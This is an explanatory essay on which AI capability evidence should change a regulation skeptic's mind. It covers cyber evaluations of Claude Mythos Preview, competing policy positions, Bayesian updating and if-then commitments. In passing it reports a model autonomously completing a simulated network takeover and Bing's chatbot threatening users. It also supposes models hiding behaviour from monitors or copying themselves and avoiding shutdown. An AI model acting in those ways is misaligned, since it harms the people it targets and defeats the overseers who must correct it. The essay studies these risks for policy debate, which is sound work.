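# Which AI capability evidence should change a regulation skeptic's mind

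## What is in dispute and how evidence bears on it

AI regulation means the laws and official requirements that govern how companies build, test and release AI systems. Since 2023, much of the argument over it has concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. A regulation skeptic opposes most binding rules on these models for now. Some skeptics expect AI to have modest effects, while others expect very powerful systems and doubt that rules written today would help. The question is which capability observations (publicly checkable findings about what AI systems can do or have done) should change a skeptic's mind, how far, and in favour of which rules.

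Two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence about Claude Mythos Preview. The American company Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but held it back from general release because of its skill at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model solved expert-level hacking puzzles 73% of the time; before April 2025, no model could solve any. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would beat a well-defended system.

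On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an executive order to vet models like Mythos, so that companies would release them only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The same month Daniel Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), called the worries about Mythos legitimate but opposed pre-approval. Castro argued that federal reviews are too slow, since safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years and AI companies often develop a model in months. Castro also argued that officials could use the power of approval for political ends, and that determined attackers would find similar capabilities in foreign models or in open-weight models, whose trained parameters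 anyone can download and run. Castro wanted more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models with the companies' cooperation.

More testing of the same sort would not settle this. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported in mid-May that when the institute tested again, a newer version of Mythos finished the network in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second network that the first version had failed to finish. These results make the hacking risk look worse, but they have no bearing on how long a federal review would take.

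### What "regulating AI" can mean

Hassett and Castro were arguing about one rule out of many. The lightest kind of rule is a transparency duty, which requires a developer to publish information about its models. Usually this is a safety framework, which lists the severe harms a model might cause, the tests for them and the precautions against them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and found this requirement in all of them. It is the basis of both California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

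Developers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, within 72 hours under the RAISE Act and on a timetable that depends on severity under S.B. 53.

Liability works through the courts after harm has happened. A legal duty of care, for example, exposes a company to claims if it fails to take reasonable precautions. Senate negotiators want one for AI firms, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, the policy writer Dean Ball doubts that the threat of lawsuits does much to prevent rare catastrophes, which he sees as a classic case for deliberate regulation.

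Voluntary and compulsory outside testing before release are quite different rules. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, invites developers to give the government access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before a wider release, and expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Illinois's S.B. 315 requires outside evaluation. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York put similar requirements in their own bills but later removed them.

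Under licensing, a company may not release a model until the government agrees. Hassett's drug-approval approach is licensing, and the Senate draft's power to block unsafe models comes close to it. A ban goes further by forbidding some kind of system or release regardless of test results. Prohibiting the publication of capable open-weight models would be an example.

The order is rough, since a harsh liability law could cost a company more than a quick test. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer another measure of an intervention's weight. They argue that an intervention is more extraordinary, and needs more justification, the more it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, the more it restricts people who did not cause them, and the more it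 bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. On this measure, a transparency law passed by a legislature ranks low, and a sudden executive order against one company's model ranks near the top.

Calling someone "against regulation" therefore doesn't fully describe their view. Castro accepts government testing and rejects pre-approval. Kapoor and Narayanan support transparency and auditing requirements. Ball backs the California and New York laws and wants licensed private bodies to verify companies' safety claims, but would not give a government regulator sole power over releases. Some of the standard objections also apply only to certain kinds of regulation. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that a safety certificate would give false reassurance, and that the cost of getting one would favour large established companies over startups.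 Both objections count against licensing but have little force against a duty to report incidents.

### What governments have done since 2023

- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which tells AI companies to run safety tests and share the results.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit.
- May 2024: Leading AI companies sign the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
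- June 2024: The European Union enacts its AI Act.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes S.B. 1047, a heavier bill that included a "kill switch" for models.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order.
- September 2025: California's governor signs S.B. 53.
- Autumn 2025: The European Commission announces plans to revise the AI Act before it has fully taken effect.
- December 2025: Trump creates a task force to challenge state AI laws in court; New York's governor signs the RAISE Act.
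- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary access before release.
- 4 June 2026: News breaks of a bipartisan House draft that would override state AI laws for three years.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.
- August 2026: The Trump administration completes its voluntary testing framework without publishing it.
- September 2026: Senate negotiators work on a bill with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.
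- October 2026: The testing framework is still secret.

Most American AI lawmaking has happened in the states. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage* counts 27 AI-related laws enacted by 14 states between 2023 and 2025, compared with one federal law. CSIS found that the most burdensome bills on frontier models failed, while more modest ones became law.

The federal government's change of course in 2026 is harder to classify. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes it to Mythos. The new arrangement is officially voluntary, but after the export controls forced Anthropic's models out of public access, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute, and Ball had made much the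 same complaint in May. The complaint is fair, and it is a reason to judge a rule by what happens to a company that declines to take part.

### Four kinds of observation

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes in four forms. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a score, like the expert hacking puzzles on which Mythos Preview reached 73%. Observations of autonomous work measure how long a chain of steps a system can complete without human help, as in the 32-step network attack. Uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without AI help. For example, a researcher might randomly assign novices to work with a chatbot or with only a search engine, then count how many in each group complete a laboratory procedure. Incidents are events outside the laboratory, such as a criminal gang using a model to break into a hospital's network.

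The four kinds of evidence differ in how directly they bear on harm. A benchmark is easy to repeat but provides only indirect evidence of harm. An incident involves real consequences, but the public account is often incomplete, and one case is weak evidence of how common such cases are.

### How evidence should move a belief

Suppose you want to know whether your neighbour is away. They were away on 20 of the past 100 days, so before looking out of the window you put the chance at 20%. This starting estimate is your prior. Then you see that their curtains are closed at noon. The curtains were closed at noon on 18 of the 20 days the neighbour was away, and on 12 of the 80 days they were home, because they sometimes sleep late. Closed curtains are six times as probable if the neighbour is away (90% against 15%), so the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly an observation supports one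 explanation over another, is six. The neighbour was away on 18 of the 30 days with closed curtains, so your estimate should rise to 60%.

An observation that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change your confidence in the claim, however striking it looks. For example, if your neighbour always parks in a locked garage, an empty street is not evidence about whether they are home.

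Stated probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events happen. If you say "60%" on many such days, the neighbour should be away on about six in ten of them. A single change of mind is also called calibrated if its size matches the strength of the evidence. Someone who jumps from 20% to 99% on seeing the curtains has overreacted, and someone who stays at 20% has ignored evidence. People with different priors can both respond correctly to the same curtains and still disagree afterwards, though strong evidence should narrow the disagreement.

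The same reasoning applies to Mythos, though the numbers are less exact. A high score on a network without defenders is likely if AI is about to make serious attacks easy, but it is also fairly likely if good defences will keep stopping most of them. The score is therefore weaker evidence for the first view than the headline result suggests. Some evidence points the other way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites skeptics who note that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its launch led to no catastrophe.

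The dispute is partly about what to compare the model with. Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* holds that the leading signals-intelligence states have probably had similar abilities for years, and that Mythos lowers the cost of using them. If that is right, the marginal risk from a major government is small, but the marginal risk from a criminal group that could never afford elite hackers may be large, even though the model's benchmark score is the same in both cases.

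### From danger to a rule

Evidence about an AI capability changes an estimate of danger, but judging a rule also requires estimating what it would cost and how much of the danger it would remove. Suppose a skeptic expects AI-assisted attacks to do $10 billion of damage a year, and thinks licensing would prevent 5% of it while costing $2 billion in delay and paperwork. Licensing would then prevent $0.5 billion of damage, which is less than it costs. If a new test result persuades the skeptic to triple the danger estimate to $30 billion, licensing would prevent $1.5 billion of damage, which is still less than it costs, so the skeptic would still oppose it.

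If licensing prevented the same 5% of the damage, it would be worth its cost once expected damage passed $40 billion, so enough evidence of danger can be decisive. A transparency duty that costs $50 million and prevents just 1% of the damage was already worth having when expected damage was $10 billion. Real catastrophic risks are harder to reduce to annual averages, but the same reasoning applies.

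A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a dispute. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, argues that the most urgent policy disputes are at bottom about whether AI is "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were. This accounts for some of the disagreement, but not for the positions of Castro, who grants the danger from Mythos, or Kapoor and Narayanan, who agree that AI poses misuse risks and expect a rough transition in cybersecurity. Their crux is whether restricting releases would keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them for long enough to matter. They estimate that what is publicly available is at most a few months behind the frontier, and would rather focus on strengthening the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids.

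This makes capability evidence harder to use, because one observation can bear on both estimates. If a freely downloadable model matched Mythos, the danger would increase, but the case for licensing American companies would probably weaken because the ability would already be widely available. Skeptics and supporters of licensing could both reasonably cite that event for their side.

People also make the opposite mistake, letting their dislike of a rule lower their estimate of the danger. Ball accuses senior Trump officials of having played down catastrophic risk for this sort of reason, and thinks it raised the odds of a panicked and much stricter response later. Supporters make a similar mistake when they treat alarm about a model as an argument that a particular rule would work. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall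 that officials in the early days of steam trains feared passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour, and neglected the danger of exploding boilers. They do not conclude that governments should wait, since waiting is also a decision and legislators can amend a law as they learn. But they concede that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision, which a skeptic may reasonably count among a rule's drawbacks.

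## The positions and what each rests on

Some opponents of AI rules worry much more than others that legislators are reluctant to revise old laws. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose drastic measures mainly because they expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, through institutions that have time to adapt. Dean Ball expects far more powerful systems far sooner, and fears that a bad law would stay in force after the guesses behind it were out of date. Other researchers reply to both that waiting for proof of harm already favours one side. Each position rests on several premises, and new evidence about AI capabilities bears on only some of them.

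### Slow effects and ordinary adaptation

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is a normal technology, meaning one that can transform society but does so over decades while people stay in charge of it. They oppose a view that Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides into three claims: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, this feedback will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and those systems will remake the world very soon after they arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep rising, but deny that the consequences will follow as quickly.

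1. AI changes the world only after people turn a new method into products, adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave the large language model as an example of a method and the AI code editor as an example of a product. A benchmark jump is evidence about methods alone. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam rewards recall, and the most valuable legal work has no single right answer to mark. No score could refute this premise, because it concerns what happens after the score.

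2. The later steps take years or decades. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working practices. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures are now old, and newer ones on hours of use would test the premise better than any benchmark. Among capability observations, long unsupervised work comes closest to bearing on it, since an agent that could learn an office's routines by itself might do some of the adapting. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of the delay comes from privacy rules, regulation and knowledge that nobody has written down.

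3. People can keep control of very capable systems without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's aims match what its developers intend. The tools are audits, constant monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what each system may access. Firms will want these tools, the argument goes, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo outlasted the more aggressive Cruise. Capability evidence could do real damage here. A model that reliably hid its behaviour from monitors would count against the premise. So would one that clearly beat trained human teams at forecasting elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and in 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would do neither.

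4. Defenders can keep up with people who misuse AI. Slow adoption is no help with this, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, because an attacker does not have to wait for any organisation to change. They rely on the balance between offence and defence, meaning whether a given ability helps attackers or defenders more. Automated tools have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download them, and they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. Real attacks, and tests against well-defended targets, bear on this premise very directly.

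5. Trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would fail, and would leave society more exposed. The knowledge needed to build capable models is widespread, and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that made nuclear controls partly enforceable. If every application relied on a few approved models, one flaw could affect them all, much as worms once spread through the world's Windows computers. The capability observation that matters is the gap between the best restricted models and the best downloadable ones. Restriction would be worth much more if that gap were several years instead of a few months.

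Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should invest in resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, including through stronger defences, transparency, early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They argue against licensing and against bans on open models. A review in the legal journal Jotwell adds that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

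The argument also has two halves, and either can be wrong without the other. The slow spread of products supports a forecast about jobs and growth, while the claims about control and defence support a forecast about catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a reader can consistently accept one half and doubt the other. Thompson did so in 2026. He noted that employment and wages were still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable, but he still worried about hacking and biological weapons. Good employment figures therefore don't answer a warning about cyberattacks.

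According to the guide, a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of the thesis, just as disappointment with GPT-5 shouldn't make anyone less skeptical. This seems to imply that nothing could change the minds of people who hold this view. The remark is right as far as it goes, because the thesis allows for rapid progress in methods, so a jump in benchmark scores is about as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false.

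But the guide also names some things that would count. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This is in tension with their claim in the main text that such a loop would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems' technical design. They were also turning a set of agent tests into an early-warning system for abilities that could transform whole fields of work, though they think reaching those thresholds of ability is necessary but not always sufficient for large effects. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong. Someone who holds such a view should therefore not expect to abandon it gradually, and has good reason to decide in advance which observations would change their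 mind.

Their position seems inconsistent on whether evidence can settle the dispute. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk and compare it to an asteroid that had a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until better measurements settled the matter. If that comparison is right, research can settle the question of misalignment too. Yet they also expect the differences between the two camps to survive any evidence. They may be right that people will keep disagreeing, but that is no reason to stop doing the research.

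### Rules that would fix the wrong path

Ball explained his view in full in December 2025, in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. He had recently spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan. He put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at more than 80%, perhaps 90%. He thought it unlikely that a model would turn on humanity by itself, but he took misuse seriously, and joked that suing Al-Qaeda after a pandemic would be small comfort. Doubt about what AI will be able to do therefore plays almost no part in his opposition to most rules, which has five premises.

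1. Nobody yet knows what form powerful AI will take. Ball's example is continual learning, the ability to pick up new skills after training. Developers might achieve it with an enormous working memory, which would leave the problem of governing AI much as it is. Or they might let a model change its own parameters as it works, which would create a whole new set of risks. An observation bears on this premise if it reveals which design has won. Higher scores on existing tests do not.

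2. Early laws steer later ones and are hard to undo. Ball describes the EU's AI Act as 110 pages that tell companies to do a good job, after which companies and officials have to ask each other what a good job is. He also expects rules that single out models by the amount of computation used in training to age badly. No test of a model can settle this. The relevant evidence is how well enacted rules have worked.

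3. Interest groups will turn a regulator's powers to their own ends. Ball expects teachers' unions, actors and therapists to fight AI that threatens their work, and cites laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services. A body created to prevent catastrophes would hand such groups a weapon. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, distrusts official discretion even more. He advocates "permissionless innovation", which *Radical Optionality* describes as a government that enforces existing law and helps industry to agree voluntary standards. A capability jump can actually strengthen this premise, because the more jobs AI can do, the more people will want to use a regulator against it.

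4. Heavy rules could crush open-weight models, which may be the best protection against concentrated power. Ball first entered the field to defend open models for this reason. He worries about a future OpenAI worth $50 trillion, and points to South Korea, where by his rough account some 30 families own companies responsible for about 60% of the economy. He also concedes that open models might turn out to be terrible. An open model that gave novices real help with a biological weapon would be strong evidence of that. One that merely kept pace with the best closed models would support his hope that power can stay dispersed.

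5. A person who wants to bind everyone needs more confidence than a person making a private bet. Ball would invest his own money on his forecast of AI's future. But 60% or 70% confidence in it isn't enough for him to recommend a policy that affects many people. This is a principle about how to act, so no finding about AI could refute it, though a finding could carry his confidence over the bar. OpenAI's first reasoning model did some of that work between his opposition to California's S.B. 1047 and his support for S.B. 53.

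Ball concludes from these premises that governments can take small steps now, such as requiring transparency, but should leave ambitious ones until the problem is clearer.

Ball already expects very capable systems, so impressive results give him little reason to change his mind. In the same interview, he said that existing methods could solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. When AI helped prove it in November 2026, the proof confirmed his forecast and left his objections to early rules unchanged. Evidence about the kind of AI that is arriving, or of open models doing real harm, should do much more to change his mind.

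Wiblin argued that governments take a long time to set up rules and institutions, so one that waits for certainty may miss the deadline. He said a government could pass rules slightly early and improve them each year, as a software company does with a product. He added that the moment of clarity Ball is waiting for may never come, since AI keeps changing. Ball replied that democratic governments are meant to react to what the public wants, and that there are good reasons not to want them to be proactive. He allowed exceptions for well-defined threats. For example, engineers know that a large quantum computer would break today's encryption, so it makes sense to replace the encryption before anyone builds one.

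This exception could grow to cover a lot. Ball listed biosecurity and cybersecurity as similar but more diffuse areas in which government should prepare early, and he supports better defence there. But if a threat is defined well enough to justify spending in advance, a supporter of regulation can ask why it isn't defined well enough to justify a narrow rule in advance. Ball's best answer is that building defences does not give any official power over which models people may use.

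Ball's point about path dependence also applies to inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share his dislike of licensing, cite social media as a case where regulators moved too slowly. Competition pushed companies toward feeds that relied more and more on recommendation algorithms, and researchers still dispute how much harm the feeds did. By the time a harm is that hard to trace, companies and users have settled into habits that are hard to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some rules open paths. American drone registrations rose quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration wrote clear rules in 2016, and a 2000 law recognising electronic signatures helped online commerce grow. But both rules dealt with a technology whose form was already fairly clear, and Ball denies that AI has reached that point.

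### Waiting for proof as a biased choice

In 2024, opponents of California's S.B. 1047 often said that the bill lacked supporting evidence. Several members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, and Governor Gavin Newsom called for an empirical approach when he vetoed the bill. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answered in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof is not neutral. Their argument has four premises.

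1. The available evidence leans toward reassurance. Companies choose what to disclose: after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers study what they can easily measure. And a harm without precedent leaves no record until it happens, just as nine successful launches preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Capability observations have a bias of their own, because companies like to advertise power. When Google announced in May 2026 that its agents had built an operating system for about $900, Kapoor and Narayanan, with three colleagues, found that it had published neither the code nor the logs. So a skeptic may reasonably discount a company's boasts, but should give more weight to a danger that a company admits against its own interest.

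2. Industries facing regulation have used demands for more evidence to delay it. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. S. J. Green, who had been head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". This premise is historical, so a finding about AI cannot bear on it.

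3. Some rules produce the evidence that is missing. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a nutrition label is a process rule. They list 15 goals for process rules, including a public institute to study AI, registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count, in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of these and the United States met one. No capability observation is necessary to justify such rules, since ignorance is the reason for having them.

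4. Process rules do little damage if they turn out to be unnecessary. The usual cost is that some companies fill in forms they did not need to. Evidence about compliance costs bears on this premise, and evidence about capabilities does not.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Limited understanding of AI can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is never a reason to postpone process rules.

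The historical cases are the weakest part of the argument. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing existing evidence. Much less evidence of AI catastrophes existed when Newsom asked for it. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also use, is a closer parallel. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. This case supports acting on a forecast when the forecast includes a mechanism that researchers can check.

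Casper and colleagues also complain that a prominent 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Readers should know about such ties, but they are no reason to reject the argument when other people make it. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not alleged to have such ties, reach a similar position.

The argument about paperwork is stronger. Companies have a legal incentive to avoid finding out about risks, because lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a dangerous design can lose a case in court. A duty to document risks reverses that incentive. Courts and journalists can ask for the documents, so the company has a reason to take precautions that will look good in them.

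Ball has an answer to at least some of this. He favours transparency, partly because it forces companies to think carefully about what they will later have to defend, but he fears the regulatory institution. Casper and colleagues consider the worry that process rules will lead to heavier ones, and say that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to act. But the teachers' unions in Ball's argument would need only an office with powers, not information about catastrophic risk. The two positions are compatible if a law requires disclosure and gives no one the power to approve models. They conflict over registration and compulsory assessments, which need officials to run them.

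### What counts as enough proof

Most of the dispute over the standard of proof is about how much damage each kind of mistake would do, rather than about science. Suppose a rule is needed with probability *p*, an unneeded rule does damage *W*, and the lack of a needed rule does damage *M*. Adopting the rule is better on average than waiting when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *M*).

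If a needless licensing law would do three times as much damage as the lack of a needed one, the government should be more than 75% sure the law is needed before passing it. If a needless reporting duty would do a nineteenth as much damage as the lack of a needed one, the government should impose it if the chance that it is needed is above 5%. One person can therefore consistently demand much stronger evidence for a licensing law than for a reporting duty.

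Ball's 60% or 70% was confidence in a general vision of the future, not in the need for any one law. If we treat it as confidence that a particular law is needed, his refusal to act at 70% makes sense only if a needless law would do at least 2.3 times as much harm as the lack of a needed one. That is quite plausible if a bad law would stay in force for decades and a missing one could be passed next year, but much less plausible if the missing law would have prevented a pandemic.

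Narayanan and Kapoor would refuse to assign a value to *p*, because there are no past AI catastrophes to estimate from, as there are with car accidents, and no exact model to calculate from, as there is in poker. Forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. They also object that a state should not restrict people's freedom for reasons that reasonable people can reject. They would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the main assumptions behind those policies prove wrong.

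This seems a sensible way to rank policies, and it favours much the same process rules as Casper and colleagues do. But anyone who decides against a rule is acting as if *p* were below the threshold, even if they refuse to state a probability. Wiblin made a related point to Ball with the example of a doctor who recommends one treatment to patients but would choose another for themselves. Sometimes a patient wants the doctor's best guess, even if the doctor couldn't defend it to a committee.

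Two publications in 2025 narrowed the dispute. After his veto, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise the state, and in June they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They accepted that policy should follow evidence, but counted modelling, experiments and historical experience as evidence alongside harms that have already occurred. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. They recommended more disclosure, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents. The following month, Rishi Bommasani, who had led the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticised, published *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* with colleagues in *Science*. The new paper argued that evidence should inform policy and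 that policy should also speed up the production of evidence, which is close to what the critics had asked for.

LawAI, a legal research institute, argues for preparation from the same starting point as Ball. It assumes there is a real possibility that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution will arrive within ten years, and that its abilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain. It also assumes that a technology this important to national security will inevitably need some government oversight. It proposes preserving "optionality", so that governments can respond well in a broad range of scenarios. Capability observations bear mainly on the ten-year assumption. Thierer would reject the assumption about oversight regardless of what was observed.

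By late 2025, people on all three sides could support disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protections without waiting for proof of catastrophe. They still disagree about how much evidence would justify stopping a company from releasing a model, and about whether anyone should have that power.

### Commitments triggered by a capability

One way to handle that remaining disagreement is to settle the rule before the evidence arrives. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Holden Karnofsky proposed promises of the form "if a model has capability X, then protections Y must be in place". If the developer can't provide the protections in time, it delays the model. In his main example, the trigger is a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is ensuring that ordinary users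 can't easily get that help. Companies can make such promises voluntarily, and governments can turn them into law.

This approach is attractive because people with very different forecasts can accept the same promise. Someone who thinks the capability is ten years away expects little burden until then, and someone who thinks it is one year away gets a rule that will be ready. Everyone also agrees beforehand what will follow from a result, which makes an awkward result harder to explain away. After an ordinary capability observation, people adjust their confidence but still have to decide what follows.

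For this to work, someone must name the dangerous capability in advance, test for it reliably, know a protection that works, and hold the developer to its promise when keeping it is expensive. Each of the three positions rests on doubts about a different part of this process.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that testing only the model can identify the danger. A request to write a persuasive email looks the same whether a marketing department or a criminal sends it, and the attacker commits the crime by combining many such harmless steps. This objection is stronger for phishing than for weapons, where dangerous requests are easier to recognise. They would also put most of the protections outside the model, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. A commitment could include such screening, although an AI company can't carry it out alone.

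Ball's uncertainty about design matters for the choice of trigger. A company might test a model before release and find that it lacks the dangerous ability, but if the model can keep learning afterwards, that result may be out of date within weeks. A good commitment would have to specify when the company must test again.

Casper and colleagues would ask who reports the result. A company that loses money when a trigger is met has a reason to test less rigorously, or to write the trigger so vaguely that it can always claim not to have met it. Their proposed rules on outside assessment and whistleblowers would reduce that risk, so a triggered commitment probably needs process rules already in force. If it also needs an official body to judge when a company has crossed the line, Ball's objection applies again, because that body will exist and attract lobbying years before any model meets the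 trigger.

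## How far one observation should move a view

People who write a trigger into a law or company policy have to judge how much a test result would change their estimate of the danger. They usually do this by feel after the result arrives, when they already know which conclusion they want. Probability theory offers a stricter method, in which each person states a few numbers before the test and then calculates what the result implies.

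### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then one multiplication:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds that the neighbour with the closed curtains was away started at 1 to 4. Closed curtains have a likelihood ratio of six, which raises the odds to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

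When a probability is small, it nearly equals its odds, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises a 0.1% risk estimate to about 1%. The same evidence raises a 25% estimate to 77%. Two people can therefore agree on the strength of a finding and end up further apart in percentage points than they began.

You can multiply the ratios from separate observations only if the observations are independent, meaning that once you know whether the claim is true, knowing one observation doesn't help you predict the other. The AI Security Institute's two rounds of tests on Mythos are not independent. If a model does well on a simulated network, a newer version will probably do at least as well, whether or not serious attacks are about to become easy. The second round therefore adds much less evidence than the first.

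### When the alarming result does not appear

A person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold after looking, each weighted by how likely they think it is. Philosophers and statisticians call this conservation of expected evidence. The neighbour's curtains are closed on 30 days in 100, and seeing them closed raises the estimate that the neighbour is away to 60%. The neighbour is away on only two of the other 70 days, so seeing the curtains open lowers the estimate to just under 3%. Weighting these two estimates by 0.3 and 0.7 gives the original 20%. If the average were higher, the person would already have a reason to raise their estimate before looking.

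Someone who says a result would alarm them must become at least a little less worried when it fails to appear. The size of the change depends on how strongly they expected the result. A supporter of licensing who gave even odds that the next generation of models would cause a disaster should revise their view substantially if nothing happens. Likewise, a skeptic who finds every failed prediction of disaster reassuring should be able to name an event that would have worried them.

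The same rule limits how far anyone can expect to move. If a person puts the risk at 0.1%, they cannot also think there is more than a 10% chance that some future finding will raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%. In general, an event to which a person gives probability *c* can multiply their estimate of the risk by at most 1/*c*, so an event they thought 50% likely can at most double it.

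### What 22 forecasters could agree to watch

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and 11 who were worried about one, and tried to find observations that would bring the two sides together (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). A catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity would not recover, by 2100. Nine of the doubters were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. The worried participants were specialists recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and its wider network.

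These people were skeptical about the risk, which is different from being skeptical about regulation. Several called their own estimates worryingly high. One thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

The doubters' median estimate began at 0.10% and the worried participants' at 25%. After eight weeks of reading, online debate and video calls, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the lasting gap, since each side could summarise the other's best arguments accurately. Even some of this small movement came from events outside the study. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because officials were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

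The participants helped produce about 250 ideas for questions that might change minds by 2030, and the researchers collected forecasts on several dozen. The best shared crux was whether METR, a group that tests leading AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would conclude that a model could plan how to copy itself, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled environment.

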